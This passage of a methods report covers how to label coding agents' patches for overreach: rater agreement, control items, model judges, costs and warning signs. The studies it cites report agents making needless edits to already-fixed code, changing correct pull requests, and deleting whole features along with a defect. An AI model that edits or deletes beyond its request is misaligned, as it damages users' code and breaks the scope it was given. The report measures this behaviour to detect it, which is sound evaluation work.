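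The 22 remaining disagreements seem to come from a difference in skill, but the team can't know that until it has compared developers with each other. Suppose two sets of developers each flag 40 patches, with 29 in common. They would disagree on 22 patches too, with a kappa of 0.66. The generalists with the note would then match developers as well as developers match one another, and the team would gain nothing by paying for developers. If the developers have 37 flags in common, they disagree on only 6 patches (kappa 0.91), and the generalists' additional disagreements probably come from a lack of skill.

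The team should therefore measure the developers' own agreement first. OpenAI's developers reached an alpha of only 0.24 on whether an issue was clear. If developers agree that poorly on overreach, their labels can't serve as a standard for anyone else, and the team should narrow its questions before it recruits generalists.

With 200 patches, each kappa in the example could be off by 0.12 to 0.15 either way. A difference of 0.30 between kappas would be convincing, but 0.10 wouldn't. Those margins may be too narrow, because they assume that the patches are independent, and patches from one project share a note and a set of habits.

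Rahman and colleagues show how much such an assumption can matter. They compared how soon developers modified code written by the agent Devin and code written by people. When they treated every line as independent, they found that developers modified Devin's code sooner in 15 of 22 versions of the analysis. When they allowed for similarities within each repository, they found this in only 3, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. A labelling team can run the same check by shuffling which raters had the note and counting how often a gap as large as the real one appears.

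Each of the three questions also needs its own kappa. In *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write code-scanning programs, three annotators checked a model judge on six sets of 100 judgments. The pooled kappa between judge and annotators was 0.85, but the kappas for the six sets, calculated from the published counts, range from 0.76 to 0.86 and average 0.82. Pooling raised the figure because positive verdicts were much more common in some sets than in others, and pooling the three questions about scope could raise it in the same way. Publishing the counts, as *CheckerBench* does, lets readers calculate the separate kappas themselves.

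The full design needs 800 labels from developers, which would take about 400 hours at 30 minutes each, and another 800 from generalists. A team that can label only 50 patches would have margins of error twice as wide, and should act only on a very large difference.

### Control items with a known answer

Raters can agree and still all be wrong, so the team should include some patches whose correct label it already knows. Clean patches are the most important of these, because raters who see only suspicious cases may learn to find a fault in every one. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, none of the flagged tasks that engineers reviewed had "not broken" as its most common label. Either the filter that flagged the tasks made almost no mistakes or the engineers had come to expect flaws.

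One way to make clean items is to reuse tasks that somebody has already solved. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) does this with FixedBench, a set of 200 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the gold patch already applied. Agents received the original issue as if it were still open, so the right response was an empty patch, though changes to comments, documentation and tests didn't count against them. The project's history showed the fix as the latest change. Five models, run in several agent products, still made needless code edits in 35% to 65% of cases.

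The wording of the instruction had a large effect on two of the models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini:

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| The issue text alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the fault, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the fault, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

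Raters should therefore see the exact instruction, since "edit the code" arguably invites an edit. The controls should also include some half-fixed tasks, where an empty patch is wrong, so that raters don't assume it is always right. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared another 150 tasks in which a weaker model's faulty fix was already in place. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly made no changes in 71% of these tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. Telling the agents to change nothing if the fault was gone raised these figures to 81% and 94%.

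FixedBench's answers depend on the quality of the gold patches. METR's maintainers accepted 68% of the gold patches they reviewed, so an agent that found more to do may sometimes have been right. A developer should read each item before it becomes a control.

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, used pull requests instead of issues. The study covers 30 small pull requests in ten open-source projects, 25 with planted defects and 5 that were correct. An agent had to review each one against the project's conventions, fix any problems and keep the change minimal. Three Claude models each went through the 5 correct pull requests five times, for 25 runs per model:

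| Model | Left the pull request alone | Edited the code | Deleted the feature | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 16 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 21.6 |

In 66 of the 75 runs, the agent changed or removed code that was already correct. When a commercial checker had examined the pull requests and reported nothing, all the agents left them alone. However, those agents were told to fix the checker's findings, so the narrower instruction may explain the difference.

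These percentages warrant more caution than the FixedBench figures because they come from only five pull requests. The instruction to "fix any problems" suggests that some exist and arguably permits small corrections. No independent reviewer assessed whether a maintainer might have welcomed the edits, and Wynter works for the company that makes the checker.

Wynter's defective pull requests can also test whether raters stop looking once the defect is gone. Working alone, Fable removed the defect in 80% of 125 runs. But in 44 of those runs (35% of the total) it removed the new feature too, usually by deleting a file that the pull request had added. A rater who checks only for the defect would pass all 44.

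*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) describes a benchmark that inserts bugs into working functions, so the smallest repair is known in advance. About half of the repairs change a single token (one word, number or symbol of code), and none touches more than two lines. A labelling team could insert a bug into a real project in the same way and prepare two patches, one that only reverses the bug and one that also rewrites `format_price`. Careful raters should pass the first and flag the second. Such pairs test attention more than judgement, since real fixes are seldom so clear-cut.

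Undoing parts of a patch automatically is a weaker source of known answers. When Goel and colleagues undid human developers' code edits one block at a time, the benchmark's tests still passed for 33% of the blocks. With extra checks on the program's behaviour, the share of blocks that appeared unneeded fell to 3%. That drop is largely a result of the method, because the extra checks use the developer's patch as the standard for what is needed. The share of needed code in agents' patches was 2.3 points higher than in developers' patches under the tests alone, but 4.5 points lower with the extra checks. When the tests pass without a block, a developer still has to judge whether the block was needed.

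Thirty clean controls are enough to identify a rater who flags nearly everything, but they give only a rough estimate of a rater's false alarm rate. If a rater flags 6 of the 30, the true rate could be from about 10% to 37%.

### Who labels what, and how long it takes

A script should first check any limits that can be listed in advance, such as permitted folders, protected files and forbidden commands. Zhu and colleagues' model judge agreed with engineers most closely on requirements of this kind, but checking them doesn't require a judge.

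Model judges then handle the cases that the rules cannot settle. The agent that wrote the patch is a poor choice for this job. Goel and colleagues asked 17 models to justify every block of their own patches and drop any they couldn't. About two-thirds of the blocks the models dropped were unneeded, but they dropped only 35.5% of all the unneeded blocks.

Professional developers label the patches the judges disagree on, every patch that all the judges flag, and a random sample of those that all the judges pass. Unmarked control items go into the same queue. The developers shouldn't see the judges' verdicts until they have recorded their own.

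Finally, maintainers from a few projects label a small reference set, which shows how often someone who knows the project would accept the developers' labels. Two maintainers should label each patch separately, because one maintainer's verdict is unreliable. Where they disagree, the reference label should be "disputed". If the comparison study shows that generalists can reliably tell what the user requested, generalists can take over answering that question at any stage.

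Published labelling times vary widely by task. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026), annotators with three to five years' experience took an average of 183 seconds to decide whether a model's explanation of a bug fix was correct. Two of them labelled each of 1,756 explanations, with a kappa of 0.78, and the work took 178 hours in total. The three full-time professionals who checked the model judge for Guan and colleagues averaged an hour per task.

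Judging a patch for scope is probably closest to the labelling by Oliva and colleagues (20 to 40 minutes a task, plus up to two hours for each new project), since the rater has to understand the surrounding code. Confirming that a rule fired correctly should take nearer three minutes. The table applies these times to an invented project with 1,000 patches from 20 repositories, with 30 minutes for each developer's label and 20 for each maintainer's:

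| Stage | Patches | Hours of labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Rules check everything and flag 60 patches, and a developer confirms each flag | 1,000 | 3 |
| Three model judges label the rest: all flag 70, all pass 720, and they split on 150 | 940 | 0 |
| Two developers label the 150 split patches, the 70 flagged ones, 80 of the 720 passed ones and 30 controls | 330 | 330, plus 80 to learn the projects |
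| Two maintainers from each of five projects label a reference set | 100 | 67 |

The total is 480 hours, compared with about 1,080 if two developers labelled all 1,000 patches. The 480 hours would fall to 370 if each developer label took 20 minutes and rise to 590 if it took 40. Using a moderator to settle disputes would add about a quarter, according to Oliva and colleagues. These figures exclude the time to write the rules, rubric and notes and to make the controls. The comparison study could take almost as long as the labelling. It makes sense for a team that expects to label many more than 1,000 patches, or whose results will set a policy for others.

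The 80 sampled patches are the only check on overreach that all the judges miss. If the developers find overreach in 8 of them, the 720 passed patches probably contain about 72 cases, although the true number could be from about 40 to 130. That could be more than the judges flagged unanimously, so a reported rate of overreach should include this estimate.

### Sending experts the cases on which models disagree

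The most detailed recent test of directing expert effort by model disagreement comes from education research. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, worked with two experts who were labelling what tutors said to their pupils, using 29 categories such as a particular kind of prompt or explanation. Six models from different companies applied an early version of the experts' written instructions to 6,595 of the tutors' remarks. He and colleagues scored disagreement on each remark with this formula, where *p* is the share of the models that chose a given label and *n* is the number of models:

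*D* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* ÷ log₂ *n*

The score is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when each gives a different label. With six models, a five-to-one split scores 0.25 and an even split between two labels scores 0.39, the highest possible for a yes-or-no question about overreach. On a graded scale, the formula gives a split between ratings of 0 and 1 the same score as a split between 0 and 3, although the second disagreement is far more serious. A team using the draft 0-to-3 scale could rank patches by the spread of their ratings instead.

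He and colleagues then compared three ways of using the experts. They could edit a model's proposed revisions to the instructions, answer a model's questions about unclear categories, or label disputed remarks and explain why. In each case, a model turned the experts' input into new instructions, and the six models applied them to 4,032 remarks that the experts had already labelled. Labelling with reasons worked best:

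| Instructions | Accuracy against the experts' labels |
|---|---|
| Experts' early version | 53.4% |
| Experts' own version after six months of revision | 57.8% |
| Early version revised from experts' edits (best result) | 53.7% |
| Early version revised from experts' answers (best result) | 60.5% |
| Early version revised from experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% |

Each expert labelled 60 disputed remarks in about 2.8 hours, without seeing the models' answers or the category each remark was chosen for. The equivalent for overreach would be to have developers label disputed patches and write down why, revise the rubric from their reasons, and run the model judges again on every patch. The developers' reasons would then also improve the labels on patches that no developer has read.

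The three hours understate the effort involved, though, because the experts had already spent about 300 hours each on the wider project and had tried the other two methods before labelling the disputed remarks. Developers who are new to a rubric would probably give less useful reasons. The experiment also covered only one project and two experts, and even with the best instructions, the models were wrong on about a third of the remarks.

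The main weakness is that experts never see the cases where all the models agree and are wrong. Rahman and colleagues had three models label why developers changed code. When all three agreed, their label matched the human one in 86.0% of commits. When they split, the majority label matched in only 54.3%. Disagreement is therefore a good guide to difficult cases, but about one in seven of the unanimous labels also differed from the human one.

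In the invented project, the judges are unanimous on 790 patches and split on 150. At those rates, about 111 of the unanimous labels and 69 of the split ones would be wrong, so experts who saw only the split patches would miss most of the mistakes. The rates may not carry over to overreach, since a commit can have several kinds of purpose and some of the mismatches may be human errors. But the same problem arises whenever there are many more unanimous patches than disputed ones.

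Revising the rubric can correct some unanimous mistakes. In He and colleagues' experiment, the categories on which the models had disagreed least also improved, from 0.66 to 0.73 on a score that combines misses and false alarms. But repeated revision won't correct a mistake that never shows up in a disputed case, such as overlooking a file deletion that is missing from every excerpt.

Using models from different companies should reduce shared mistakes but not eliminate them. He et al. found that labels varied much more between companies' models than between models from the same company, and that prompting a model to imitate different experts made little difference. The team still needs the random sample of unanimous passes, and should not replace it with cases that a model flags as doubtful.

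### Signs that the arrangement is failing

| Sign | What it points to |
|---|---|
| Raters flag clean controls or merged human patches about as often as agent patches | They are reacting to size or refactoring, or they expect every patch in the queue to be faulty |
| Raters miss planted overreach | They are rushing, or the form leaves out the command log or the full diff |
| Developers disagree mostly on patches whose requests they scored as unclear | The requests don't settle the scope, and more training won't help |
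| Most disputes come from one or two projects | The notes on those projects leave out a convention |
| The judges rarely disagree, but developers find overreach in the sample of passed patches | The judges share a mistake, probably because of the rubric or what the excerpts omit |
| Developers almost never overturn a judge | The judge is very good, or the developers can see its verdict first |
| Maintainers object to patches that developers passed, and give the same reason each time | The project has an unwritten rule, which the team can add to the note |
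| Labels get faster and agreement rises, while accuracy on the controls falls | Raters are tired, copying one another or pasting patches into the same chatbot |
| The share of flagged patches jumps between two months | The agents, the judge's model or the raters' standards have changed |

A jump in flagged patches is the hardest sign to interpret, because vendors often replace their models and a judge running on a new version may apply the same rubric differently. The team can keep 50 old patches with settled labels and have the judge and a few developers relabel them whenever the rate of flagged patches changes. If the old patches get different labels, the raters or the judge have changed. If they don't, the agents are probably changing more code than before, or users are sending vaguer requests.
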